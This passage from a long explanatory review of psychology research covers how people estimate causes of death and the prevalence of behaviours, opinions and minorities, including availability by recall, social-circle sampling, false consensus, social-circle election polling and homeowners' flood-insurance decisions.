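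His results do not overturn the finding about suicide and homicide either, because he tested dramatic causes as a group, and people can misjudge one pair without misjudging the whole group. The 2015 survey, in which most Americans failed to rank suicide above homicide in their own state, suggests that this mistake has lasted.

### What averages can hide

Nearly all of these results compare averages. Averages are useful for finding errors that many people share, because individual mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but they are much less useful for learning how any one person reached an answer. If half of a group thinks a disease kills 100 people a year and the other half thinks it kills 10,000, the geometric mean is 1,000, though nobody in the group gave that estimate. The Oregon researchers' individual data no longer exist in usable form, so nobody can check how often this happened.

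Averaging people's answers can also make a source of information look more useful than it was to any one of them. The 61 Oregon students who reported on deaths among people they knew gave tornadoes an average of 1.07 and diabetes 1.31, on a scale where 1 meant they knew nobody who had died that way. These averages correctly suggest that diabetes kills more people, but they also imply that at most 31% of the students knew anyone who had died of diabetes and at most 7% knew anyone who had died in a tornado. At least 62% therefore knew nobody who had died of either cause, and could not have used their acquaintances to judge which kills more people.

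So the average estimate can closely match the cases among the average student's acquaintances even if most students judged in some other way. To find out whether people use the cases they know, researchers have to compare each person's answers with the cases that person knows. Pachur reports that the German and Swiss teams also analysed their participants individually and reached conclusions similar to those from the averages.

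## Tests of whether people count cases among those they know

Researchers cannot watch people search their memories, but they can test whether people give the answers that counting cases would produce. They express several rules a person might follow as formulas and collect the information each formula needs. Each formula predicts which of two causes of death people will call more common, and the researchers check which formula's predictions come closest to people's answers. The rule that fits best may still not be the one people use, because the researchers may not have tested the right rule.

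Hertwig and colleagues compared four rules in this way in a 2005 study of German students. Since 1978, psychologists had used the availability heuristic to explain the Oregon results, but Hertwig's team knew of nobody who had derived specific predictions from it and tested them on judgements of risk.

### Four rules written as formulas

Under availability by recall, a person thinks of everyone in their social circle (family, friends and acquaintances) who died of each cause and chooses the cause with more deaths. People know different people, so for a group the researchers predicted the share who would choose each cause:

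share choosing A = cases recalled of A ÷ (cases recalled of A + cases recalled of B)

If a group recalls 12 deaths from A and 3 from B, the formula predicts that 80% of people (12 ÷ 15) will choose A. To get the counts, the researchers asked 40 people how many deaths from each of the 41 Oregon causes they could recall in their social circle. They asked two other groups of 60 about cases of cancer and of infectious disease.

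The fluency rule is a version of the availability heuristic based on ease of recall. People read familiar words more easily than unfamiliar ones, so a person might assume that the cause with the more familiar name is more common. The researchers measured familiarity by counting how often each cause appeared in a 1.2-billion-word archive of German print. The phrase "died from breast cancer" appeared 3,302 times. They then used these counts in the formula in place of recalled cases.

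The regressed-frequency rule comes from research suggesting that people register how often things happen without trying to. On this view, people know roughly how common each cause is, but their estimates regress toward the mean, as they did for letters:

regressed frequency = true frequency − 0.1 × (true frequency − average frequency)

The researchers took the factor of 0.1 from an earlier study of students' estimates of death rates. In Germany, the 41 causes averaged about 40,700 deaths a year. The formula raises homicide from 800 deaths to about 4,800, and suicide from 11,670 to about 14,600, so it predicts that about 75% of people will pick suicide as the more common cause of death.

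Under the risk-category rule, a person knows only how deadly each type of risk is. In Germany, diseases killed an average of 4,835 people each, accidents 860 and natural hazards 25. Someone using this rule would correctly judge that ovarian cancer kills more people than lightning, but could only guess between ovarian cancer and lung cancer, since both are diseases.

To treat the rules alike, the researchers also pulled the recalled cases and the newspaper mentions towards their averages.

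### Two rules that fit almost equally well

The Oregon researchers suggested that people might recall about as many deaths from rare causes as from common ones. The German counts contradict this. The number of cases people recalled had a rank correlation with the true frequency of 0.77 for the 41 causes of death, 0.61 for cancers and 0.43 for infections. The correlations for newspaper mentions were lower, at 0.74, 0.44 and 0.23.

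In the first experiment, 110 students in Berlin chose the more common of two causes of death, two cancers or two infections. They were right 71% of the time for causes of death, 68% for cancers and 81% for infections. The risk-category rule cannot explain the results for cancers and infections, because it implies that people only guess when they compare two cancers or two infections. Paying half of the students for accuracy made no difference in this experiment or the later ones.

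A second experiment tested individuals. Another 80 students judged all 276 possible pairs of either 24 cancers or 24 infections. This time the researchers measured fluency by how quickly each student recognised a disease's name, and ignored differences of less than a tenth of a second. Afterwards, the students wrote down how many people they knew who had had each disease.

| Rule | Share of pairs where the rule gave an answer | Cancer choices it predicted | Infection choices it predicted |
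|---|---|---|---|
| Availability by recall | 24% | 78% | 62.7% |
| Fluency (speed of recognition) | 77% | 69.8% | 56.6% |
| Regressed frequency | 100% | 62.8% | 62.1% |

Availability by recall predicted choices best where it applied, but it applied to only a quarter of the pairs. In the others, the student recalled the same number of cases of both diseases, often none. Using recalled cases where possible and a coin toss otherwise would match only about 55% of a student's choices on average.

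Regressed frequency has a higher overall score, but this is weak evidence of how people think. Pulling two numbers towards the same average never reverses their order, so for a single person the rule always picks the disease that is truly more common. Its score is therefore the percentage of questions the students answered correctly.

Each student's choices on pairs where the rules disagreed were more informative. For cancers, availability by recall best matched the choices of 22 of the 31 students whom the researchers could classify. For infections, regressed frequency best matched the choices of 17 of 26.

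Across the 736 pairs in the two experiments, availability by recall and regressed frequency predicted people's choices almost equally well. The typical error in the predicted percentages was 19.8 points for availability by recall, 20.5 for regressed frequency, 26.6 for fluency and 29.2 for risk category. None of the rules was precise, since an error of 20 points means, for example, predicting that 80% of people will choose a cause that only 60% chose.

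The tie is surprising because regressed frequency assumes that people know roughly how common every disease is, while availability by recall assumes that they rely on only a handful of cases. But the cases people know partly follow the true frequencies, so the two rules often predict the same answer. Their predictions were most alike for infections and least alike for cancers, which makes cancers the better test. Availability by recall did much better than regressed frequency on cancers in the second experiment, though the two were about equal on the smaller set of cancers in the first.

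The rules also differ in the mistakes they can explain. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most people chose the less common risk, which regressed frequency cannot predict. Availability by recall predicted this mistake in 162 of the 199 pairs, but it also predicted a mistaken majority in 74 pairs where most people were right. It therefore matched the majority's choice in at most 625 pairs, compared with at most 537 for regressed frequency. Availability by recall probably lost this advantage because it predicted the size of the majorities poorly. A few recalled cases can change its prediction a lot.

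The researchers also asked 164 students to estimate numbers of deaths or cases. Someone who knows two people who died of stroke cannot turn that directly into a national total, so availability by recall predicts only the order of the estimates. It predicted the order about as well as regressed frequency did. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three, as were estimates of countries' populations in an earlier study.

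Hertwig and colleagues used these estimates to test whether regression toward the mean could explain the primary bias. The bias appeared as usual when they started from the true figures, but it reversed when they started from the estimates, with causes that people thought were rare proving more common than estimated. Random error would produce both patterns, but the two were not quite symmetrical, so it may not be the full explanation.

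The researchers also used the spread of the students' estimates to calculate how often random error would make an estimate for the rarer cause higher than one for the more common cause. Across 106 pairs, these predictions correlated at 0.84 with the share of students who had chosen the rarer cause. This is weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because the calculation starts from the students' average estimates, which already include any error the students shared.

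### Counting cases or consulting a feeling

People may also judge a risk by how it makes them feel, which Paul Slovic and others named the affect heuristic. Someone who dreads leukaemia more than a bad fall might therefore conclude that leukaemia kills more people. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann compared this heuristic with availability by recall in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012).

In the first experiment, 33 students in Basel, 30 of them women, compared 24 cancers by how many people each kills in Switzerland. They also said how much the government should spend to save one person from dying of each cancer, and how many people they knew who had died of it. To measure dread, the researchers asked them to rate each cancer on 12 characteristics, such as whether people can control the risk.

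On pairs where both rules made a prediction, availability by recall predicted 74% of the students' choices about frequency, and dread predicted 54%, little better than chance. For choices about spending, availability by recall predicted 60% and dread 62%. The researchers had expected feelings to matter more for spending, because the question makes people think of one person who might die rather than a statistic.

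The second experiment used the 41 Oregon causes and 85 students. Availability by recall again predicted choices about frequency better than dread did, but by less (81.5% against 76.7%). A smaller gap is to be expected, because the causes students dreaded in this experiment were often familiar ones, so the two rules tended to agree. In the first experiment, the cancers students dreaded were not the ones they had known people die of. The rules were within three points of each other on spending and on a question about which cause carries "a higher risk of dying from it". The answers therefore depend partly on whether a survey asks about the number of deaths or about risk.

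The students also counted the deaths they could recall from news, novels and films.

| Cause | Deaths a year in Switzerland | Median estimate | Average cases recalled among people they knew | Average cases recalled from the media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1,334 | 300 | 1.27 | 6.3 |
| Diabetes | 1,633 | 120 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Asthma | 145 | 50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Homicide | 67 | 50 | 0.20 | 80.2 |
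| Flood | 0 | 15 | 0.02 | 126.4 |

Unlike the Oregon students, the Swiss students gave a higher typical estimate for suicide than for homicide, although they recalled far more homicides from the media. The question was easier in Switzerland, where suicide killed 20 times as many people as homicide. Their estimates for homicide and asthma were equal, although asthma killed more than twice as many people. Pachur and colleagues mention this as a case where the media may have misled people. But the students had known slightly more people who died by homicide than of asthma, so their own experience could explain the mistake just as well.

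Across all 41 causes, the estimates correlated at 0.87 with cases among acquaintances and at 0.38 with cases from the media. Pachur later reanalysed these Swiss data to test whether people overestimate dramatic deaths.

In most choices, the students had known equal numbers of people who died from each of the two causes. On these pairs, adding cases from the media to the count predicted 49.5% of choices about which cause was more common, no better than chance, while dread predicted 65%. So when people had no relevant cases to count, their answers followed their feelings more closely than what they remembered from the news.

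The researchers then tested rules that combine case counts with dread. The largest group of students (35%) fitted a rule that counts cases first and uses dread only if the counts are equal. Another 32% fitted a rule that adds the two together, 17% fitted one that starts with dread, and 16% fitted one that uses only cases or only dread. The first two groups were too close in size to tell which rule was more common.

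### Changing how many cases people look for

The researchers in these studies only measured what people recalled, but in *How do People Judge Risk?* Efendić (2021) tried to change it. He asked 143 Americans, recruited online, about 11 causes of death. For each cause, a computer chose at random whether to ask them to list two or eight people they knew who had died of it, and whether to show them an upsetting picture, such as a car crash. They then rated how the risk made them feel, estimated how many Americans die of it each year, and said how much public money should go to saving one person from it.

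Participants gave higher estimates of deaths and larger sums of money when the computer had asked for eight people. In the assertiveness experiment described earlier, by contrast, asking for more examples lowered people's ratings. But 62.5% of the answers in Efendić's study listed nobody. Participants may have taken the number eight as a hint that such deaths are common, as Efendić intended, which they could do without recalling anyone. The difference could therefore be a form of anchoring.

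Efendić suggests that recalling deaths makes people feel worse about a risk, and that this feeling raises their estimates. The evidence for the first step is limited, because people felt about the same whether the computer had asked for two names or eight. If people who recalled more deaths felt worse, that may be because they had lost more people, which the experiment did not control. The pictures were also a weak test of feeling, because they lowered people's ratings by only about one point on a 100-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The study therefore cannot show that feelings matter less than recalled cases.

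### Searching one circle at a time

Availability by recall requires a person to go through everyone they know before answering, whereas in Simon's account of choice a person stops once they have found enough. In *The Mind as an Intuitive Pollster*, Pachur, Hertwig and Rieskamp proposed a rule that also stops early, and they found in *Intuitive judgments of social statistics* (2013) that it was competitive with other models in describing people's judgements. Schulze, Hertwig and Pachur (2021) developed the idea into the social-circle model in *Who you know is what you know*. The model describes social sampling, which means inferring facts about a population from the people one knows.

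The model divides the people someone can think of into four circles: self, family, friends and acquaintances. The person starts with one circle and counts the cases of each kind in it. If the difference between the two proportions reaches a threshold, they stop and choose the more common kind. Otherwise they move to another circle.

For example, suppose a man wonders whether depression or eating disorders are more common. Two of his relatives have had an eating disorder and one has had depression. Among his friends, one has had an eating disorder and four have had depression. If he starts with his family, eating disorders make up 67% of the cases and depression 33%, a difference of 33 points. With a threshold of 20 points, he stops there and answers "eating disorders". With a threshold of 50 points, he goes on to his friends, finds a difference of 60 points in favor of depression and answers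 "depression". If he counted everyone, he would find three cases of eating disorders and five of depression, and would also answer "depression".

The model has two sources of randomness. Each circle has a weight, and a circle with a larger weight is more likely to come early in the search. The comparison with the threshold also includes random error, so the same person might stop on one occasion and continue on another. The four weights, the threshold and the amount of error differ from person to person, and researchers estimate them from each person's choices.

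The threshold resembles Simon's aspiration level but applies to evidence instead of outcomes. The weights address a question Simon left open, which is what people consider first. They do so only after the fact, because researchers need a person's answers to estimate the weights.

Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2022), in *Does Social Sampling Differ Between Online and Offline Contacts?*, tested the social-circle model on judgments about holiday destinations. They asked 138 people in the UK which of two countries more UK residents visit, for all 78 pairs of 13 countries. Participants were right about 81% of the pairs. They then listed everyone they knew who had been to each country. The researchers compared two versions of the model with counting everyone and with guessing. One version grouped people into family, friends and acquaintances, and the other grouped them by whether the participant usually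 met them in person or online. The version based on type of contact best fitted 36% of participants, the version based on relationship 30%, counting everyone 27%, and guessing 7%.

A separate team, Linford, Priniski and Lu (2024), found a larger advantage for limited search in *Social Sampling in Decision Making for Online and Offline Activities*. They asked 169 Californian students which of two national parks has more visitors or which of two social media platforms has more users. The social-circle model matched 78% of choices about parks and 76% about platforms, compared with 71% and 70% for a model that counts everyone. The students' ranking of the ten parks had a correlation of −0.32 with the real one, so a rule that assumes people know the true order would have predicted their choices badly, whereas their mistakes partly followed from whom they knew.

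A model with six adjustable numbers per person will match choices more easily than one that simply counts. Both teams used statistical methods that penalise this flexibility, but the percentages from California are not corrected for it, because the researchers calculated them on the same choices they had used to fit the model.

The Californian students may also have reported their counts without recalling individual cases. The median student in the social media group reported 396.5 contacts in all, more than anyone is likely to have recalled one by one. A student who thinks Instagram is popular may assume that most of their friends use it, so that their choices and counts both come from the same belief. Hecht and colleagues avoided some of this problem by asking people to list individuals.

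People may lose little accuracy by stopping their search early. In *Going round in circles*, a paper on how social structure limits search, Schulze and Pachur (2019) found diminishing returns from sampling more people.

### Online and offline contacts

Social media lets people see the lives of many acquaintances they seldom meet. If people counted these contacts like any others, their judgements would reflect what users choose to post. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024), in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, estimated how much weight people gave to online and offline contacts in the holiday study and in another study, in which 132 UK residents compared how common 15 health issues were. Participants gave less weight to contacts they knew mainly online than to those they usually met in person.

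The weight depends on the question, though. Linford and colleagues found that online contacts had an average weight of 0.35 when students judged social media platforms and 0.21 when they judged parks. The weight of offline contacts was 0.24 for platforms and 0.33 for parks. This seems sensible, since someone's online contacts are a natural place to look for users of a platform.

In this model, a low weight means that a person tends to consult a circle late, not that they distrust it. A woman who can answer from her own travels and those of her friends never needs her online contacts, however reliable she thinks they are. In the 2022 study, the people whose answers fitted the version based on type of contact relied most on their own trips. This makes it hard to tell how they sorted everyone else, because a person who stops at their own experience never reaches the circles that differ between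 the two versions.

### Young participants and late questions

Most participants in these studies were students, and many were young women. Young people have known few people who died. The Basel students recalled an average of 4.8 deaths from all diseases combined, and for four of the 24 cancers, none of the 33 students in the first experiment could recall a death. This limits how often they could have used availability by recall. Older people would have more deaths to count, but they have also had more time to learn about risks in other ways, so they might rely on availability by recall either more or less than students do.

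Question order is a further difficulty. In the studies that compared each person's choices with their own recalled cases, the choices came first. Someone who has just said that suicide kills more people than diabetes may then search their memory harder for suicides, or count a doubtful case, so their recall would match their judgement without having caused it. Asking about recall first could instead prompt people to use cases they would otherwise have ignored. Hertwig and colleagues' first experiment avoided both problems by taking the counts from different people. Availability by recall still did as well as regressed frequency there, but counts from other people cannot show what the people making the choices recalled.

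Recalled cases and judgements might also match because both follow the true frequencies. Pachur and colleagues checked this in Basel by holding the true frequencies constant, and a correlation of about 0.5 remained in both experiments. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but students could still have learned from parents or doctors about the same risks that killed people they knew.

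## Surveys and network studies of how common people think a behaviour is

A student may not know anyone who has died of stomach cancer, but she knows dozens of people who drink, vote and worry about money, and she can always draw on her own case. Studies that ask people to estimate the frequency of an opinion, income or habit therefore show how people use local information when they have plenty of it, mostly from people like themselves.

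### One's own view as evidence

In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would carry a sandwich board around campus, and what percentage of their peers would agree to. Students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who refused. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, the tendency of people who hold a view or do something to think it is more common than others think it is. The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so it can appear even when one group is exactly right.

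The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that such a difference need not be a mistake. He reasoned like the smoker described earlier, who knows only their own habit and so estimates that 67% of people share it. Counting oneself helps because most people are, by definition, in the majority. Someone who always guesses 50% will typically be wrong by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 24 for someone who counts themselves.

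The difference between the groups should shrink as people learn about others, but slowly at first. If two friends have asked the same ten strangers whether they smoke, and only one of the friends smokes, their estimates of how common smoking is should still differ by about 8 percentage points.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) tested what people meant by words, including the names of animals and politicians, and asked them how many others would answer as they did. People expected about two thirds to agree with them, whether the true agreement was almost zero or as high as 80%. Their estimates were close to the 67% that Dawes's argument gives a person with no other information. People can't tell from their own answer alone that it is unusual, but if they had useful information about others, they would have expected less agreement on their more unusual answers, and they mostly did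 not.

### From a circle of friends to a whole country

Most people know about more cases than their own, but their friends tend to resemble them in age, income, religion and much else, which sociologists call homophily. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, proposed a model of how people use such a circle to make estimates for a country. Their social sampling model uses the whole circle and predicts percentages, whereas in the social-circle model a person searches one group at a time and may stop early.

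A person first considers what share of their circle falls at each level of some characteristic, such as seven levels of income. They then move each share towards the average share:

estimate = average + s × (share in circle − average)

With seven income levels, the average share is 14.3%. s lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller s means more smoothing. If s is 0.5 and 10% of a woman's circle is at the lowest income level, she estimates that about 12% of the country is. The researchers suggest that smoothing could come from noise in memory, from people deliberately allowing for how unusual their friends are, or from people starting with equal shares and updating them.

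This process can make people look vain or modest when they are neither. Suppose 60% of a country's people have no health problems, 25% have a few, 10% have several and 5% have many. A man whose social circle matches the country, and who smooths with s at 0.5, will estimate these shares as 42.5%, 25%, 17.5% and 15%. If he has a few health problems himself, he will think 32.5% of people are in worse health than he is, when only 15% are. Psychologists call overrating oneself in this way self-enhancement.

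The same percentages could describe wealth, with 60% of people at the lowest of four levels. A woman at the second level would then think 32.5% of people are richer than she is, when only 15% are. She would seem to underrate herself, which psychologists call self-depreciation, although she has reasoned exactly as the man did.

Homophily makes some people's errors larger than others'. Someone in poor health might have a circle in which 20% of people have several health problems and 15% have many. With the same smoothing, this person will estimate that 42.5% of the country has several or many. A healthy person whose circle has only 10% in those two groups will estimate 30%. So people in poor health will seem to flatter themselves most.

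The researchers looked for these patterns in a representative Dutch panel. In the first survey, 1,646 people reported their position on ten characteristics, such as household wealth, health problems and work stress, and estimated what percentage of Dutch adults were at each of seven levels. Three months later, 1,416 of them estimated these percentages for the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

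Participants' averaged reports about their circles were closer to the truth than their averaged estimates for the country on all ten characteristics. Where most Dutch people were doing well, as with health problems, participants overestimated how many were doing badly. Where most were near the bottom, as with personal income, household wealth and number of dates, they overestimated how many were doing well. The researchers calculated each person's apparent standing from the estimates, without asking participants to compare themselves with others.

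Three other explanations fit less well. If people distorted the facts to feel better, they would not have made themselves look worse off on income, wealth and dates. If people who do badly at something were also worse at judging others, they would have made larger errors throughout, but the better-off made errors as large or larger on those same three characteristics. Regression toward the mean can produce errors in both directions, but it predicts the same errors for the better-off and the worse-off. Galesic and colleagues found that their own model's predictions were more accurate than those of regression for all ten characteristics among worse-off people and for seven among better-off people.

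That last comparison slightly favoured the social sampling model. It started from what participants had said about their own circles, while the regression model started from the true national figures, which are the same for everyone. Someone who likes to spread percentages evenly across seven boxes will do so both when describing their circle and when estimating the national figures, so the social sampling model's predictions will fit partly because of how that person fills in forms.

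### When people think their own view is rare

People who hold a view sometimes give a lower estimate of how common it is than other people do, which psychologists call false uniqueness. To explain both effects, *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018) replaced the smoothing formula with steps that a mind might carry out.

In a hypothetical country, 60% of people vote red and the rest vote blue. A red voter's social circle is 72% red. She knows her friends are not typical, so she leaves out the tenth who are most like her, all of whom vote red. That leaves 62 red voters in every 90 people, or 69%. She then recalls only nine in ten of those red voters, so she estimates 62%. A blue voter's circle is 42% red. He leaves out a tenth, all blue, which raises the red share to 47%, and imperfect recall lowers it back to 42%. The red voter's estimate is 20 points higher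 than the blue voter's, which is a false consensus effect, even though hers is only 2 points too high.

If friends resembled each other less, the two circles might be 63% and 56% red. By the same steps, the red voter would then estimate the red party's share at 53% and the blue voter would estimate it at 56%. Red voters would think the red party less popular than blue voters think it is, and both groups would underestimate its share.

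The Dutch data offer some support for the step in which people leave out those most like themselves. On average, participants thought their own category was less common in the country than in their circle. But smoothing alone could produce this, because it lowers the estimate for whatever is most common among a person's friends.

The researchers tested the prediction about homophily by asking 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten yes-or-no characteristics. Americans showed false consensus on six of the ten and Germans on two, with false uniqueness on the rest. In both countries, estimates leaned more towards false consensus for characteristics on which friends were more alike. The correlation was 0.50 in the United States and 0.61 in Germany, but with only ten characteristics, chance would produce correlations that strong about one time in seven and one time in sixteen, respectively. The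 researchers also relied on participants' descriptions of their friends to measure homophily, and people who imagine that their friends are like them will report both more homophily and more consensus.

The wording of the question also matters. In another study, 104 Americans estimated the share of people who had a trait, such as smoking, the share who did not, or both. False consensus was largest when people estimated the share of the group they did not belong to, as when smokers estimated the share of non-smokers, and smallest when they estimated the share of their own group. The model predicts this, because people fail to recall some members of whichever group the question names.

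### A year group that reported on itself

All these tests relied on what people said about their friends. Giese and Hoffmann, in *Socializing social sampling models* (2023), asked the friends as well. They invited all 112 first-year psychology students at the University of Konstanz. In November 2018, 108 students answered, and 104 answered again the following May. The students reported seven things about themselves, including alcohol, study time, income and meat consumption (the paper's abstract counts eight). They then estimated how their acquaintances in the year group, and the year group as a whole, would answer. Each student also marked their friends and acquaintances on a list of names and photographs, so the researchers could compare what students believed about their acquaintances with what those acquaintances had reported.

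| Average per week | Year's own reports | Students' estimate for the year | Acquaintances' own reports | Students' estimate for acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks, November | 5.3 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Alcoholic drinks, May | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Hours of private study, November | 10.7 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| Hours of private study, May | 6.2 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Students still made errors when they judged their acquaintances, although their errors about drinking in May were smaller. If they knew their own circle well and went wrong only in generalising from it, these errors should have disappeared. Reported study time fell by more than 40% between November and May, while the estimate for the year stayed at 7.9 hours, which was too low at first and then too high. Neither a wish to feel more hard-working than one's peers nor close observation of one's friends can explain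 both errors.

Students' beliefs about their acquaintances predicted their beliefs about their year group, but were only weakly related to what the acquaintances reported. The typical correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.33 between students' beliefs about their acquaintances and their own behaviour. Giese and Hoffmann concluded that students mostly projected their own habits onto their friends, and through them onto the year group.

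The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average student had about 35 acquaintances in a year of 112, so the circles overlapped heavily. If the acquaintances were a random selection, average drinking would usually differ between two students' circles by less than one drink a week, which is too little to expect anyone to detect. The errors in the averages are harder to explain, since students thought their acquaintances drank about two drinks a week more than the acquaintances reported. Some of that gap may come from students who understated their own drinking.

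The researchers also extended the 2018 model so that a person could draw on only the closest part of the year group. A simpler version, in which students drew on everyone regardless of closeness, did about as well. Among the students the researchers could classify, it best described 39 of 71 in November and 38 of 77 in May. But the version that best described a student in November did not predict which would do so in May. The simpler version also assumed that students recalled less than half of what they had observed. With so much forgetting, the model may mainly reflect a general drift of estimates towards the middle and show little about whom students thought of.

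### Uncertain answers that drift towards the middle

Americans greatly overestimate the size of minorities. In two YouGov polls, they guessed on average that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian, 29% bisexual and 21% transgender. The true figures were about 3%, 4% and 0.6%. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) argued in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* that most of the error comes from the way people handle uncertainty about any proportion, though writers often blame prejudice, fear or television.

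On their account, someone unsure how many Cambodian Americans there are will combine their impression with a general sense of how large groups usually are. This is the same sensible shrinkage that could explain the narrow range of people's estimates of deaths. The researchers express this in odds, the ratio of people in a group to people outside it, because other research suggests that people think about proportions in this way:

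log odds of answer = w × log odds of impression + (1 − w) × log odds of a typical group

The weight w is how much a person trusts their impression. If a typical group is half the population and w is one quarter, a person with perfectly accurate impressions would answer 30%, 31% and 22% to the three YouGov questions. The match with the actual answers is only an illustration, because the value of one quarter comes from those answers, but a single value of w accounts for errors ranging from a factor of 7 to a factor of 35.

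Landy and colleagues tested the idea on two surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the shares of their compatriots who were, for example, Muslim, Christian, unemployed or over 65. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share of residents born abroad. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second. Allowing for this pull towards the middle reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second.

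Allowing for the error the model predicts sometimes reversed the apparent bias. Respondents in every country in the first survey overestimated the size of their immigrant population, in one case eightfold, but most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that the model explained the errors far better than feelings about particular groups did. Americans made the same errors about how many people have a valid passport or own a washing machine, which fear is unlikely to explain.

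Averages can exaggerate how far each person shifts an answer. If four in five people correctly say 3% and the rest pick a number from 0 to 100 at random, the average will be about 12%, even though no careful respondent moved towards the middle. This would still count against explanations based on prejudice, because random guessing has nothing to do with the group in question.

The account also does not explain where people's impressions come from. The researchers assumed that these were accurate on average, but someone who has never seen a census must have learned from acquaintances, the news or some other source. The social sampling model addresses this and also pulls estimates towards the middle, so the two accounts are compatible. They would conflict only if people with different friends gave the same answers.

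*Interplay between social contact and media exposure* reports a survey of 866 Americans in which white respondents' estimates for their neighbourhood were linked to their social circle. People of colour overestimated their own group more often than white respondents did, for both their neighbourhood and the country, which resembles false consensus. Overestimates were more frequent for the state and country than for the neighbourhood and city. Both accounts predict this, because people know less about distant places.

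Other critics think people who are rare in a group attract attention. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, cite their earlier experiments, in which participants saw sets of Black and White faces. When 45% of the faces were Black, participants estimated more than 50%. A pull towards a figure below 50% could not have produced that estimate. Participants also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces.

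Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had already objected that the difference between the groups rested on a single experiment, and that people also overestimate how common blue marbles are when a few are mixed with red ones. Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication, and accept that both processes probably contribute. Their experiments are good evidence that something besides uncertainty affects judgements of faces people have just seen. They are weaker evidence about surveys of whole countries, where the pull towards the middle explains most of the error without salience.

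### Asking voters about their friends

Pollsters usually ask people how they will vote. A social-circle question instead asks them what share of their friends, relatives and other contacts will vote for each candidate. A 2018 study led by Galesic found that such questions improved predictions of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections. *On the Robustness of Social-Circle Surveys* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes a growing body of evidence that social-circle questions estimate a population's preferences better than questions about people's own preferences.

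If 1,000 respondents each report on 20 contacts, the answers cover as many as 20,000 people, including some who would never talk to a pollster. Respondents may also find it less embarrassing to disclose a friend's unpopular choice than their own. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that betting markets and surveys asking who will win an election often predict the result better than polls of voting intentions, also because bettors and respondents use what they know about other people.

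He used simulated populations of 1,000 people to test when the method should work. With perfectly random samples, it helped only when the sample was small. Real samples are not random. When supporters of a policy were more or less likely to respond than its opponents, asking respondents about their social circles roughly halved the error in small samples, even if each respondent knew only one other person's view. The method kept its advantage when respondents knew a contact's view only 51% of the time and otherwise assumed that the contact agreed with them, and also when they mixed almost entirely with like-minded people. These results come from simulations, but they answer the objection that friends are too alike, and too poorly understood, to add anything.

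Ahlstrom-Vij also tried to reduce projection directly. In 2019 he asked 352 Americans to estimate what share of survey respondents would support a second term for Donald Trump or, in one group, what share owned a car. Some of those asked about Trump first read that people tend to overestimate how many others share their political views. This warning significantly weakened the link between their own opinion and their estimate, whereas the warning about newspapers given to the Oregon students had no effect. The difference may arise because people know the direction in which their own opinion biases their estimate. Weakening the link does not necessarily make estimates more accurate, since Dawes's argument implies that some link is reasonable.

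The success of social-circle questions seems at odds with how little the Konstanz students knew about their acquaintances' habits. Acquaintances' politics may be easier to observe than their drinking, because people discuss politics. Pooling answers also removes errors that differ from person to person, so a poll can be accurate even when each respondent is a poor judge, but it cannot remove errors that respondents share. If a pollster had estimated drinking in the year from the Konstanz students' answers about their acquaintances, the result would have been at least two drinks a week above the students' own reports, however many students took part.

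## Observations of behaviour after disasters and illness

Unlike the Konstanz students, who lost nothing by misjudging how much their friends drank, a homeowner who misjudges the chance of a flood may lose most of what he owns. He therefore has a strong reason to look beyond his own memories and acquaintances. Records of what people buy and do after a disaster or illness give some idea of whether they do this.

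### Who bought flood insurance

From 1969 the American government offered subsidised flood insurance on existing houses, and few owners bought it. To find out why, Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California in 1974 (*Disaster Insurance Protection*, 1978). They chose the sample so that about half had insurance.

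Almost three quarters of owners in flood areas had not known about local flooding when they moved in, and more than 60% of uninsured owners did not know they could buy insurance. Most uninsured owners expected no federal money after a disaster, so counting on relief was not their reason for going without insurance.

The researchers then checked whether each owner's decision made sense given that owner's own beliefs. They asked owners to estimate the premium, the likely damage and the chance of a severe disaster. To help owners judge small probabilities, interviewers showed them a card with a newborn boy's chances of reaching various ages, from 1 in 2 for age 70 to 1 in 100,000 for age 108. The researchers then divided, roughly, the price of a dollar of cover by the chance of needing it. Anyone who dislikes risk should buy insurance if the result is 1 or less. The researchers thought that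 hardly anyone should buy it if the result is above 10.

| What the owner believed | Flood, insured | Flood, uninsured | Earthquake, insured | Earthquake, uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would suffer no damage | 10% | 29% | 2% | 12% |
| Could not estimate the premium or the chance | 19% | 50% | 12% | 66% |
| Insurance a bargain (1 or less) | 42% | 9% | 33% | 5% |
| Insurance possibly worthwhile (1 to 10) | 9% | 3% | 20% | 4% |
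| Insurance far too expensive (over 10) | 20% | 9% | 33% | 13% |

A fifth of the insured owners in flood areas and a third of those in earthquake areas had bought insurance that was a very bad deal by their own estimates. Among the uninsured in flood areas, only 21% expected damage and gave enough figures to work out whether insurance was a good deal. Nearly half of those had turned down insurance that was a bargain by their own estimates. The inconsistency between estimates and decisions may be greater than this, because some uninsured owners may have given a low chance of flooding to justify a decision they had already made.

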